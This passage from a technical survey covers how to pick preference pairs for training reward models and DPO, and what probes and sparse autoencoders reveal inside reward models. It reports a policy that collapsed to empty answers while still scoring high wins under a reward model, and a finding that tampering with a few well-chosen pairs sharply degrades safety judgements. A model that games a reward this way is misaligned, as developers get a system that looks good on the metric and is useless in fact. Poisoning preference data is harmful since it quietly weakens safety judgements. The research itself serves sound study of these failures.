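Sending random pairs to the oracle instead of uncertain ones gave worse results, but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle answers. Some of the reduction in oracle answers therefore comes from the thousands of answers that the embedding supplies instead, and the rest comes from choosing which pairs to send to the oracle.

### Distances between written answers

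Text embedding models make it easy to measure how much the chosen and rejected answers in a preference dataset differ. The usual measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two answers' embeddings. It is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Answers that are further apart in a ranking also tend to have a larger cosine distance.

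Embedding distance describes the queries but reveals little about the preferences. The distance stays the same if someone swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so it can't show whether raters prefer accuracy, length or a friendly tone, or which of these a reward model will learn. The choice can also matter when the distance is small. "Jacob Zuma" and "Cyril Ramaphosa" are probably close in most text embeddings, but only one is the right answer to the question about South Africa's president.

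*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It finds that greater contrast between answers helps mostly because the chosen answers in such pairs are better, while the quality of the rejected answers matters less. A reward model might respond differently, since it has to score bad answers as well as good ones.

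Text embeddings can also select old comparisons that suit the current model, much as on-policy queries do for robots. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) had GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, answer the prompts in a preference dataset. They used an embedding trained to capture style to measure how similar these answers were to the stored ones, and kept the 2,000 most similar comparisons. They trained a reward model on those comparisons, trained the language model on the reward model's scores, and then repeated the process with the updated language model.

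The table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the resulting model's answers more helpful than those of a model trained the usual way, with a reward model fitted to randomly chosen comparisons.

| Which stored answer had to be similar | Against 2,000 random comparisons | Against 75,000 random comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 55% | 41% |
| Chosen in half the cases, rejected in the other half | 53% | 55% |
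| Rejected | 57% | 55% |
| Chosen | 59% | 41% |

Two versions beat a reward model trained on far more data. But the version that did best against the model trained on the small random set was among the worst against the one trained on the large set. Each figure comes from 1,000 judgements and is uncertain by about 3 percentage points, so sampling error in the judgements doesn't explain the reversal. More likely, the training runs vary a lot. No human raters took part, and Krishna and Sahoo note that larger models might behave differently. The filter matches only style, so it may keep comparisons of answers that sound like the current model's but contain quite different mistakes.

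## Which pairs of answers should be compared when training language models?

A language model can produce more answers to the same prompt on demand, whereas a robot's behaviour has to be carried out or simulated before anyone can judge it. Thirty answers to one prompt make 435 possible pairs, so the developer has to choose which pairs to compare. The developer also has to choose the prompts. A simple factual question may produce 30 nearly identical answers, while a request for advice may produce 30 different ones.

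The reward model also has a head start, because the underlying language model can already turn a prompt and an answer into a list of features before the reward model is trained on any comparisons. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, this list has 4,096 features, according to Liu and colleagues' survey. If developers keep the features fixed and train only the last layer, they can compute the uncertainty of that layer alone, which is far easier than computing it for the whole network.

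Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model. It treats

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the score of answer y to prompt x. Here π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability it gave before this training, and τ is a constant. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so every answer scores 0 and DPO predicts a 50% chance for every pair. A pair with an obvious winner can therefore still teach the language model a lot, even if a separate reward model would already predict the rater's choice.

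### Thirty models answer each prompt

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared nine ways of picking pairs for about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters write one answer each. The system then works through the prompts 64 at a time:

1. A frozen, previously trained reward model turns each answer into features, and 20 small networks each predict a score from them. The average is the answer's predicted quality, and the standard deviation measures the uncertainty.
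2. The system adds and subtracts one or two standard deviations to get an upper and a lower bound for each answer.
3. A selection rule picks two answers to each prompt.
4. A judge decides which answer is better, and the 20 networks train on the comparisons collected so far.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so two networks could make the same prediction for every pair and still give different scores, which would look like uncertainty. The training therefore pulls the scores towards zero. It also keeps each network near its own random starting weights, so that the 20 networks don't converge on the same predictions.

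The judge, an AI model called Qwen3 235B, rates each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The answer with the higher average wins. On the AlpacaEval chat benchmark, the judge's choices matched people's 63% of the time.

Two of the rules are new, and both favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the upper bound of one answer minus the lower bound of the other. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each answer between its bounds and takes the answer with the highest score. It then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. Suppose a prompt has four answers:

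| Answer | Lower bound | Predicted score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| B | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| C | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | −1.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

DeltaUCB pairs A with C because the largest plausible gap between their scores is 3.5 − (−1.5) = 5, compared with 4.8 for A and D. D has a lower predicted score than C, but C might be even worse. DRTS pairs either A or B with D about 83% of the time and with C otherwise.

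Three older rules come from research on finding the best option through comparisons. DTS (double Thompson sampling) picks the highest-scoring answer in each of two random draws. MaxMinLCB picks the answer that does best under pessimistic assumptions, then pairs it with its strongest rival. Both would pair A with B. InfoMax picks the pair whose win probability is most uncertain, here the two weak answers, C and D.

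### No rule wins on both measures

Melikidze and colleagues used the pairs from each rule to train a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, and to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO, which they tested on four benchmarks. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in percentage points, and the judge's average ratings of the winning and losing answers.

| Rule | Winner's rating | Loser's rating | Language model | Reward model |
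|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| DTS | 4.9 | 4.6 | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 | 1.6 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | +13.7 | +10.0 |

MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 answers and pairs the best with the worst, so it needs far more labels. DeltaQwen needs no labels because it always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and treats the large model's answer as better. DeltaQwen produced the best language model but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in the pairs. A reward model trained on them may learn little more than to recognise the larger model's style.

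DRTS and DeltaUCB come near the top on both measures, but their lead in reward modelling is doubtful. The researchers tuned each rule's settings separately for the two measures, so a rule's two results may come from different sets of pairs. When they repeated both rules with five random seeds, the reward models gained 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the single run with random pairs. On three other collections of prompts, the two rules scored between 1 point below and 4 points above random choice.

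The advantage for the language model is more robust. Over five seeds, the gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons outperformed 60,000 random ones. This saves labels but not necessarily computation, since generating all the candidate answers took about 600 GPU-hours.

The difference in quality between the two answers seems to matter more here than the quality of the chosen one. DTS found excellent chosen answers but paired them with rejected answers that were almost as good, and DPO learned little from those pairs. This result is hard to reconcile with another finding. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that contrast helps mainly because pairs with more contrast tend to have a better chosen answer.

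Much of the advantage also depends on using DPO. With SimPO, another method that trains a language model directly on comparisons, random pairs gave a gain of 16.6 points, compared with 18.1 for DRTS and 17.5 for DeltaUCB. Results with SimPO varied by about 1.5 points between seeds, so these differences are small. Random pairs with SimPO also did better than any rule with DPO. (The average is dominated by AlpacaEval 2, where an AI model judges the answers.)

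The pool of answers mattered at least as much as the rule. With DRTS and DPO, answers from all 30 models gave a gain of 11.2 points, and answers from only the five largest and five smallest gave 9.0. Answers from the 15 largest models gave 1.7, because a pool of uniformly good answers lacks the large gaps in quality that the rule is designed to select.

### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tests a related rule on candidate answers that the language model itself writes during training. The rule keeps the prompts for which the model's answers are least predictable, then selects the pairs of answers to those prompts with the largest gap in DPO's score. The paper compares this rule with random selection, using the same number of labels for each. The experiments use four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the labels come from reward models or from OpenAI's GPT-5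 family. The judge that provides the labels also compares the trained model's answers with those of the starting model.

The table shows how often the trained model won in the harmlessness tests with two of the stronger judges, on average over three runs.

| Judge | Trained model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
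| GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Selection gave a higher average in five of the six tests with two other reward models, Beaver and DeBERTa. But a model whose answers are useless can still have a high win rate under these reward models. In one run with Beaver, Gemma's answers got shorter until, after 500 steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver still scored the trained model's answers higher than the original ones more than 70% of the time.

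Selection did help prevent such failures. With DeBERTa as the judge, Gemma lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on general benchmarks after training on random pairs, but only 0.4 after training on selected ones. The loss with random pairs varied greatly between runs because only some of them collapsed. Selection helped the stronger base models much less, and it increased the time for each round of selection and training from 9 seconds to 181.

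The paper attributes the weak results to a model's own answers already being relevant enough for random pairs to work well. The pool test in *ActiveUltraFeedback* suggests another reason. Answers from a single model probably differ less in quality than answers from 30 models, so few pairs may have a large quality gap. DPO's score is also a poor guide early in training, when it is close to 0 for every answer. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

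Active selection has had similar trouble in other language tasks. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) studied why selection rules fail to beat random choice with 100 to 500 examples. Neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the chosen examples correlated with test performance. The order of the examples and their interaction with the pretraining data mattered more. These translation tasks don't involve preference pairs, but many rules for choosing pairs also rely on informativeness and diversity.

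### Shrinking the range of plausible weights

Optimal design starts from the uncertainty about the reward weights. After some comparisons, the plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the best estimate. This ellipsoid is longest in the directions that the comparisons have tested least.

Suppose the reward has only two weights, one for accuracy and one for friendliness, and that the Fisher information from earlier answers adds up to

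$$M=\begin{pmatrix}16&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The ellipsoid is then an ellipse, four times as wide in the friendliness direction as in the accuracy direction. The next pair could differ by 2 units of accuracy or by 1 unit of friendliness. If we leave out the factor p(1 − p), adding a pair with feature differences Δφ changes the determinant to

$$\det(M+\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top)=\det(M)\,(1+\Delta\phi^\top M^{-1}\Delta\phi)$$

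The accuracy pair raises the determinant from 16 to 20, and the friendliness pair raises it to 32. The area of the ellipse is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so the accuracy pair shrinks it by 11% and the friendliness pair by 29%. D-optimal design therefore picks the friendliness pair, although its two answers differ less. The related G-optimal design selects comparisons to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about any pair.

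A real reward model has thousands of last-layer weights without names like "accuracy", but the calculation is the same. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a Laplace approximation to estimate such an ellipsoid for about 512 last-layer weights. The system draws a plausible set of weights and takes the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival that is strong, one whose chance of winning is very uncertain, or one chosen by a mix of the two criteria.

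Cercola and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another AI model, PairRM, in place of a person. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs was 59.7% with the best mixture and 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. All five mixtures did better than random choice. After 3,500 comparisons, the best mixture reached 63.5% and random choice 54.9%, but this was a single run, and random choice scored lower than it had with fewer comparisons. The best mixture was an equal one at 1,400 comparisons and one with only strong rivals at 3,500. They measured only the reward model's accuracy, not the performance of a language model trained on its scores.

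### Pairs whose winner is still in doubt

Uncertainty about the difference in reward between two answers matters when it leaves unclear which answer is better. This depends on the size of the difference as well as the size of the uncertainty. Suppose the estimated difference is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range, 1 to 5, is above zero, so it's clear which answer is better. The second ranges from −0.8 to 1.2, so either answer might be better.

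Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore ask about the pair with the highest value of

$$D-|\hat d|$$

where d̂ is the estimated difference and D is its margin of error. This is how far the margin has to shrink before the winner is clear. It is −1 for the first pair and 0.8 for the second, so the rule picks the second.

Zhao and Jun give an example in which their rule needs far fewer answers. Suppose there are d pairs, each testing a separate weight. The true difference is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. Always choosing the question with the least precise estimate spreads the questions evenly and takes roughly d/ε² answers to find every winner. Zhao and Jun's rule stops testing a pair once its winner is clear, so it takes roughly d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 10,000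 answers compared with 200.

They also prove a more general result for a second, more complicated algorithm. It divides its questions so as to minimise the largest value of

$$\frac{\text{uncertainty about a pair}}{\text{size of its true difference}}$$

The main term in the number of labels the algorithm needs is close to the lowest possible for any method that reliably finds every winner, up to a factor that depends on the largest true difference in reward. This factor is below 1 if the difference is 1 but about 19 if it is 5, and the full bound has further terms and logarithms. The proof assumes that a linear reward and the Bradley–Terry formula describe the raters exactly. For the guarantee to hold, the algorithm must also repeat all its questions at the end and fit the final reward model only to the new answers.

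Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, whose labels are human choices. They kept the features of a small Gemma 2 model fixed, trained only the last layer, and repeated the test with 50 random splits of the data. Their rule predicted held-out human choices more accurately than random selection and four active methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, while picking the pairs closest to a predicted tie started poorly and improved quickly later.

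In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight new answers to a prompt, and two larger reward models, not people, scored its choices. Zhao and Jun's rule again came first on average, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Comparing only near-ties can also fail badly. Zhao and Jun tested their more complicated algorithm on 100 artificial pairs, 40 hard and 60 easy. The answers in the hard pairs all differed in the same direction, while those in the easy pairs differed in many directions. The rule that picks near-ties kept choosing the hard pairs, which revealed little about the other weights. The rule did much worse than every other method, including random choice.

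Zhao and Jun's rule favours close pairs, while DeltaUCB and DRTS favour lopsided ones, but the studies measure different things. Close pairs help a reward model rank similar answers correctly, whereas lopsided pairs give DPO a strong example of what to write and what to avoid. Zhao and Jun don't establish how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it. Their best-of-eight test is only partial evidence, because it uses the reward model to choose between answers from a language model that doesn't change.

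### Asking only when the model is unsure

A system can take pairs as they come, instead of ranking them all, and send a pair to a rater only when its uncertainty about that pair exceeds a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) proves that such a system eventually stops sending pairs to raters.

The determinant explains why. Suppose the system asks about a pair only if ΔφᵀM⁻¹Δφ is more than Γ². Every question then multiplies the determinant by at least 1 + Γ², so the determinant has to grow exponentially. But the features have a limited size, so their sum can't make it grow that fast for long. With d features, the questions must stop after about d/Γ², apart from logarithms. Ji and colleagues set Γ to about g/√d, where g is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer to a prompt and any worse one. This gives a limit of about

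$$\frac{d^2}{g^2}$$

questions, however many prompts arrive. The total reward lost by giving worse answers along the way is at most about d²/g.

The limit doesn't predict how many labels a real system needs. With 4,096 features and a gap of 1, d²/g² is almost 17 million. The algorithm also needs the value of g in advance, and Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values if g is unknown.

The practical version, ADPO, adapts the idea to DPO. When the language model is confident about which answer in a pair is better, ADPO trains it on that prediction. Otherwise, ADPO collects a label. In the 2024 experiments, ADPO used about half as many labels as ordinary DPO and scored 0.35 percentage points higher on a set of benchmarks. The abstract published at ICML 2026 says, more cautiously, that ADPO matches DPO.

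The labels in Ji and colleagues' experiment appear to come from an AI judge, although the paper describes them as human preferences. The data is the set of about 62,000 comparisons used to train the Zephyr chatbot, and Melikidze and colleagues list Zephyr among the models trained on AI-judged comparisons. The main result compares ADPO with DPO trained on all the labels, so it doesn't show whether it matters which half gets labels. Testing that would also require training DPO on a random half.

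### Choosing who answers

With human raters, the system can also choose whom to ask. Liu and colleagues describe a model in which rater j prefers answer 1 with probability

$$P_j(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r_1-r_2)\big)$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards and β_j measures the rater's reliability. At β_j = 0 the rater guesses, and at high values the rater almost always picks the answer with the higher reward. The Fisher information is now proportional to β_j²p(1 − p), so the value of a question depends on both the pair and the rater:

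| Difference in reward | Information from a careless rater (β = 0.5) | Information from a careful rater (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.001 |

For the close pair, the careful rater gives about seven times as much information as the careless one. For the obvious pair, the careless rater gives about 20 times as much, because the careful rater's choice is almost certain in advance. But this holds only if careless raters' mistakes follow the formula, which ordinary slips don't.

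A single reliability score for each rater is also too simple, since a doctor may judge medical answers well and computer code badly. Liu and colleagues' method, dual active learning, lets a rater's reliability vary with the type of conversation and uses D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the rater together.

All of this treats disagreement between raters as error. If two raters want different things from a chatbot, the model may assign lower reliability to the one whose choices fit the shared reward less well. A system that sends most close questions to the "reliable" rater will learn that person's preferences more precisely and collect less data from the other. Liu and colleagues ask whether to learn an average preference, a separate one for each group or person, or some compromise. A selection rule can't settle this, so designers have to decide before the rule can calculate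 which comparison is most informative.

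## What do analyses of a reward model's internal representations find?

Many selection rules for language models use the features that the reward model computes just before its score. If developers keep those features fixed, no choice of comparisons can teach the reward model about anything the features leave out. Researchers have therefore started to examine what reward models compute internally and which of those computations affect the score.

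### Which parts of a picture affect the reward

The earliest work used saliency maps, which show how strongly a network's output depends on each part of its input. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* applied them to learned rewards in 2020. For small images, it calculated how much the predicted reward would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter.

One test used a grid world in which the agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal block. Computing the true reward requires two pictures, one showing where the goal was before the move and one showing where the agent is after it. A saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the second picture. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so the researchers guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible.

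They checked this with pictures that never occur in the game. The predicted reward was close to 1 when there was no goal, although the agent had achieved nothing. It was close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them, and negative when there were many goals. This explains why the learned reward would lead an agent to an object that destroys the goal.

For Atari games, the researchers blurred one region of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most. It changes at the same moment as the reward, so the network could detect points without learning anything else about the game. Breakout's score display changes one step too late for this to work.

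When the researchers removed the display, the predicted rewards in Seaquest became much noisier, but an agent trained on them still scored 540, compared with 712 for one trained with the display visible. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the display. A saliency map can therefore show what a reward model depends on without predicting how an agent will behave. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, while a tiny change can alter it completely if it swaps the best and second-best options.

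These networks were trained on the true reward of each step, which is much more informative than people's comparisons. Networks trained on comparisons could rely on incidental details at least as easily.

### Predicting labels from the activations

The last layer of a reward model for text computes the score as r = h·w, where h is the network's final list of activations and w is a list of weights. A probe is a new set of weights trained on h to predict something else, such as whether the answer is harmful, while the network that produces h stays unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new answers, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can use.

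*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six such tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels come from two existing datasets of rated answers. Each probe trains on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 answers, and each test set has about 1,000. The Easy version has two labels per task, such as harmful and harmless, and the Hard version adds a third between them.

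The table shows the accuracy of the probes for four models, in percent.

| Task | GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Eurus-RM-7B | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama 3.1 8B baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 90.9 | 82.2 | 54.5 | 80.4 |
| Helpfulness | 71.1 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| Correctness | 72.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 | 69.4 |
| Coherence | 69.9 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| Complexity | 91.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| Verbosity | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.1 |
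| Easy average | 79.6 | 78.4 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
| Hard average | 67.0 | 66.1 | 44.4 | 62.0 |

GPM-LLaMA was trained from the same language model as the baseline, on a large collection of preferences. Huo and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that reward models capture human preferences, although none ranks high on every task.

The Easy scores are less impressive than they look. Five reward models with 2 to 8 billion parameters all score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and 82.2% appears more than once on verbosity. The likeliest explanation is that these probes gave the most common label every time. Judging by RM-Gemma's scores, a probe that did this on all six tasks would average about 74%, only a point below the baseline. Harmlessness is the only Easy task on which the models clearly differ.

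More encouragingly, the probe's accuracy was correlated with downstream performance. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two language models and between 50,000 and 400,000 randomly chosen comparisons. They then used each reward model to train the same chatbot with reinforcement learning, and measured how often its answers beat the original chatbot's. For every task, the correlation between the probe's accuracy on the Hard version and the chatbot's win rate was above 0.8.

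MRMBench scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the chatbot's overall win rate, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. An AI judge decided most of the comparisons between chatbot answers, but human judgements on 200 prompts also correlated strongly with the probe results for coherence, complexity and verbosity. However, the ten reward models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. More data could improve both the probe results and the chatbot, so the correlation might be weaker among reward models trained on equally large datasets.

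The same activations can help detect unreliable scores. Huo and colleagues grouped labelled answers by their activations, calculated the centre of each group, and measured each new answer's distance from every centre. During reinforcement learning, they ignored answers far from all the centres. The chatbot's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% when they kept every answer and 54.3% when they discarded the same number at random.

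They also interpret a short distance to the harmlessness groups as a sign that the score relies on harmlessness. That doesn't follow, because the distance doesn't involve the weights w that produce the score. The method may work simply because reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar answers.

### How far training moves the activations

A different approach compares the activations of two networks directly. Individual activations rarely correspond between networks, so researchers compare the overall geometry instead. The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks process the same answers, which gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per answer and one column per activation. After subtracting each column's average, the simplest version of the score is

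$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is high if answers that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. It is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation or a change of scale.

A high score doesn't mean that the second network has kept the information a rater cares about. Suppose a network has two activations, one for an answer's topic (3 or −3) and one for its accuracy (1 or −1). Four answers cover all the combinations. A second network has the same activation for topic, but gives 0 for accuracy every time. Then

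$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}36&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top X=Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}36&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and CKA is 36² / (36.2 × 36), or 0.99. The second network can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the score hardly drops because topic accounts for most of the variation.

For this reason, Le, Cao and colleagues (May 2026) used CKA together with probes in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They studied reward models trained on one preference dataset and tested on pairs from another. A smaller reward model supplied the labels, to imitate people supervising an AI system more capable than they are.

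One reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learned from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. It predicted 75.7% of the preferences in new HelpSteer3 pairs, but only 54.4% of those in Anthropic Helpful, where guessing would give 50%. Le and colleagues suspected that training had replaced generally useful features with ones specific to HelpSteer3. Their method, ANCHOR, therefore adds a penalty to the usual loss:

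$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{preference}}+\lambda\,D$$

D is the average squared difference between the reward model's final-layer activations and the original language model's, summed over the two answers. With ANCHOR, accuracy rose to 77.6% on HelpSteer3 and 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful.

The researchers then compared each trained model with the original, using CKA and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds weighted sums of one network's activations that correlate with weighted sums of the other's. Most of the change was in the middle and final layers, and ANCHOR generally reduced it. The penalty is designed to do this, so the reduction doesn't explain the better accuracy. A penalty a hundred times as strong kept the activations closer to the original ones, but accuracy on Anthropic Helpful fell to 58.2%.

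To test more directly whether the activations had kept useful information, Le and colleagues trained a linear probe for each reward model on the correct HelpSteer3 labels, then evaluated it on all three helpfulness datasets without further training. The table shows each probe's accuracy in percent.

| How the reward model was trained | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
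| Ordinary training | 71.07 | 55.06 | 69.33 |
| With a term that encourages confident predictions | 70.19 | 58.96 | 70.05 |
| ANCHOR | 75.19 | 59.95 | 70.25 |

Compared with ordinary training, ANCHOR raised the probe's accuracy by 4.12 percentage points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback. On the two unfamiliar datasets, it beat the confidence term by only 0.99 and 0.20 points, so some of the improvement there may not depend on keeping activations close to the original.

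The probe predicts overall preferences, so it can't show whether the activations retained information about, say, accuracy or only about length. ANCHOR also failed in one case, when a Qwen model learned from HelpSteer3. At every penalty strength, that model predicted the preferences in Anthropic Helpful less accurately than the small model that had supplied its labels.

### Rewriting activations as sparse features

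Probes find only the properties that researchers decide to test. A sparse autoencoder can suggest properties that nobody chose in advance. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features z, almost all of which are 0, and then tries to rebuild the original:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to 0. Training adjusts the two matrices and b so that x̂ is as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active for each answer, a feature often represents a single recognisable theme. To find the theme, researchers collect the passages that activate the feature most and describe what those passages have in common, usually with the help of a language model.

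A theme alone doesn't reveal whether the reward model uses the feature. If the autoencoder reads the final activations, which the reward model multiplies by its weights w, there is a direct way to calculate this. *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, includes the method. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, which is a column of W_dec, and changes the score by

$$z_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

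If w is (2, −1) and a feature's direction dᵢ is (0.6, 0.8), then w·dᵢ is 0.4, so the feature adds 2 to the score when its activation is 5. Because the reconstruction isn't perfect, even the full set of features leaves a small part of the variation in reward unexplained (*reward-lens*, 2026).

### A reward model built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid this gap by making the features part of the reward model. They first train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of a language model as it reads 50 million ordinary text sequences. Their reward model, SARM, then discards the second half of the language model and computes its score directly from the features:

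$$r=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

The encoder stays fixed while the weights and the earlier layers learn from about 80,000 preference pairs. Training those layers can change what activates a feature, so Zhang and colleagues labelled the features afterwards. GPT-4o read the passages that activated each one and wrote a description. Four examples show how the weights match the descriptions:

| Theme of the feature | Weight in the score |
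|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 |
| Derogatory or offensive content | −0.00083 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 |

The feature descriptions sometimes fit the passages only loosely. The passages for the "ethical considerations" feature include a standard offer to answer more questions, and those for the "derogatory" feature include advice to live frugally and use aliases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

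To test whether the features control the score, the researchers picked the feature most strongly associated with safety and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of good answers to safety-related prompts rose clearly, while other scores hardly changed. A weight has no effect when its feature is inactive, so the test mainly confirms that this feature is active on good answers to safety-related prompts.

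Making the reward score interpretable didn't make it less accurate. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong conventional reward model. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the benchmark score to 68.4. The features learned from ordinary text therefore seem to help in judging answers, even though the autoencoder learned them without seeing any preferences.

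### Finding the features that separate safe from unsafe answers

Researchers can also look for features in an existing reward model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper first released in 2025, trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the activations three quarters of the way through the network. To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activations over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

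$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. It keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely the highest-ranked features related to safety, and kept 32 with the top rating. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o's ratings matched people's ratings more than 80% of the time. Some of the 32 features respond to refusals of illegal requests, protection of personal data or warnings about stereotypes. Others respond to insults or instructions for hacking.

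The descriptions don't always match the direction of a feature's effect. The feature with the highest score, 0.59, is more active in chosen answers, yet GPT-4o described it as representing content that promotes harm or discrimination. Perhaps the feature responds to any mention of these subjects, including in a refusal.

The score s compares activations with the raters' choices, so it doesn't show whether the reward model uses the feature. To test this, Shi and colleagues made one safety feature five times as strong while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 ordinary chat pairs. The chosen answers' rewards rose by an average of 1.04 in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. This is direct evidence that the feature affects the reward, but the test covered only one feature and a few answers.

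### Choosing training pairs by feature

Shi and colleagues also used the features to test whether the choice of training pairs changes what a reward model rewards. For each pair, they measured how much more strongly the chosen answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did, and how much less strongly it activated the unsafe ones. They ranked the pairs by these differences, then trained new reward models on altered versions of the dataset.

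Removing a small share of the lowest-ranked pairs made the new reward models better at ranking safe answers above unsafe ones, by at most about 2 percentage points. Removing random pairs made little difference. Removing more low-ranked pairs didn't keep increasing the benefit, perhaps because some of them were useful borderline cases.

In a separate test of how vulnerable reward models are to corrupted data, tampering with a small share of the highest-ranked pairs made safety judgements much worse but left judgements of ordinary chat about as good as before. Tampering with random pairs barely affected safety judgements. A small share of well-chosen comparisons can therefore have a large and quite specific effect on a reward model.

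This method selects pairs after raters have labelled them. The ranking depends on which answer a rater chose, and the features come from a reward model already trained on all the pairs, so nobody could use the method unchanged to decide which new pairs to show people. The experiments also cover only models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

### Features for length, format and flattery

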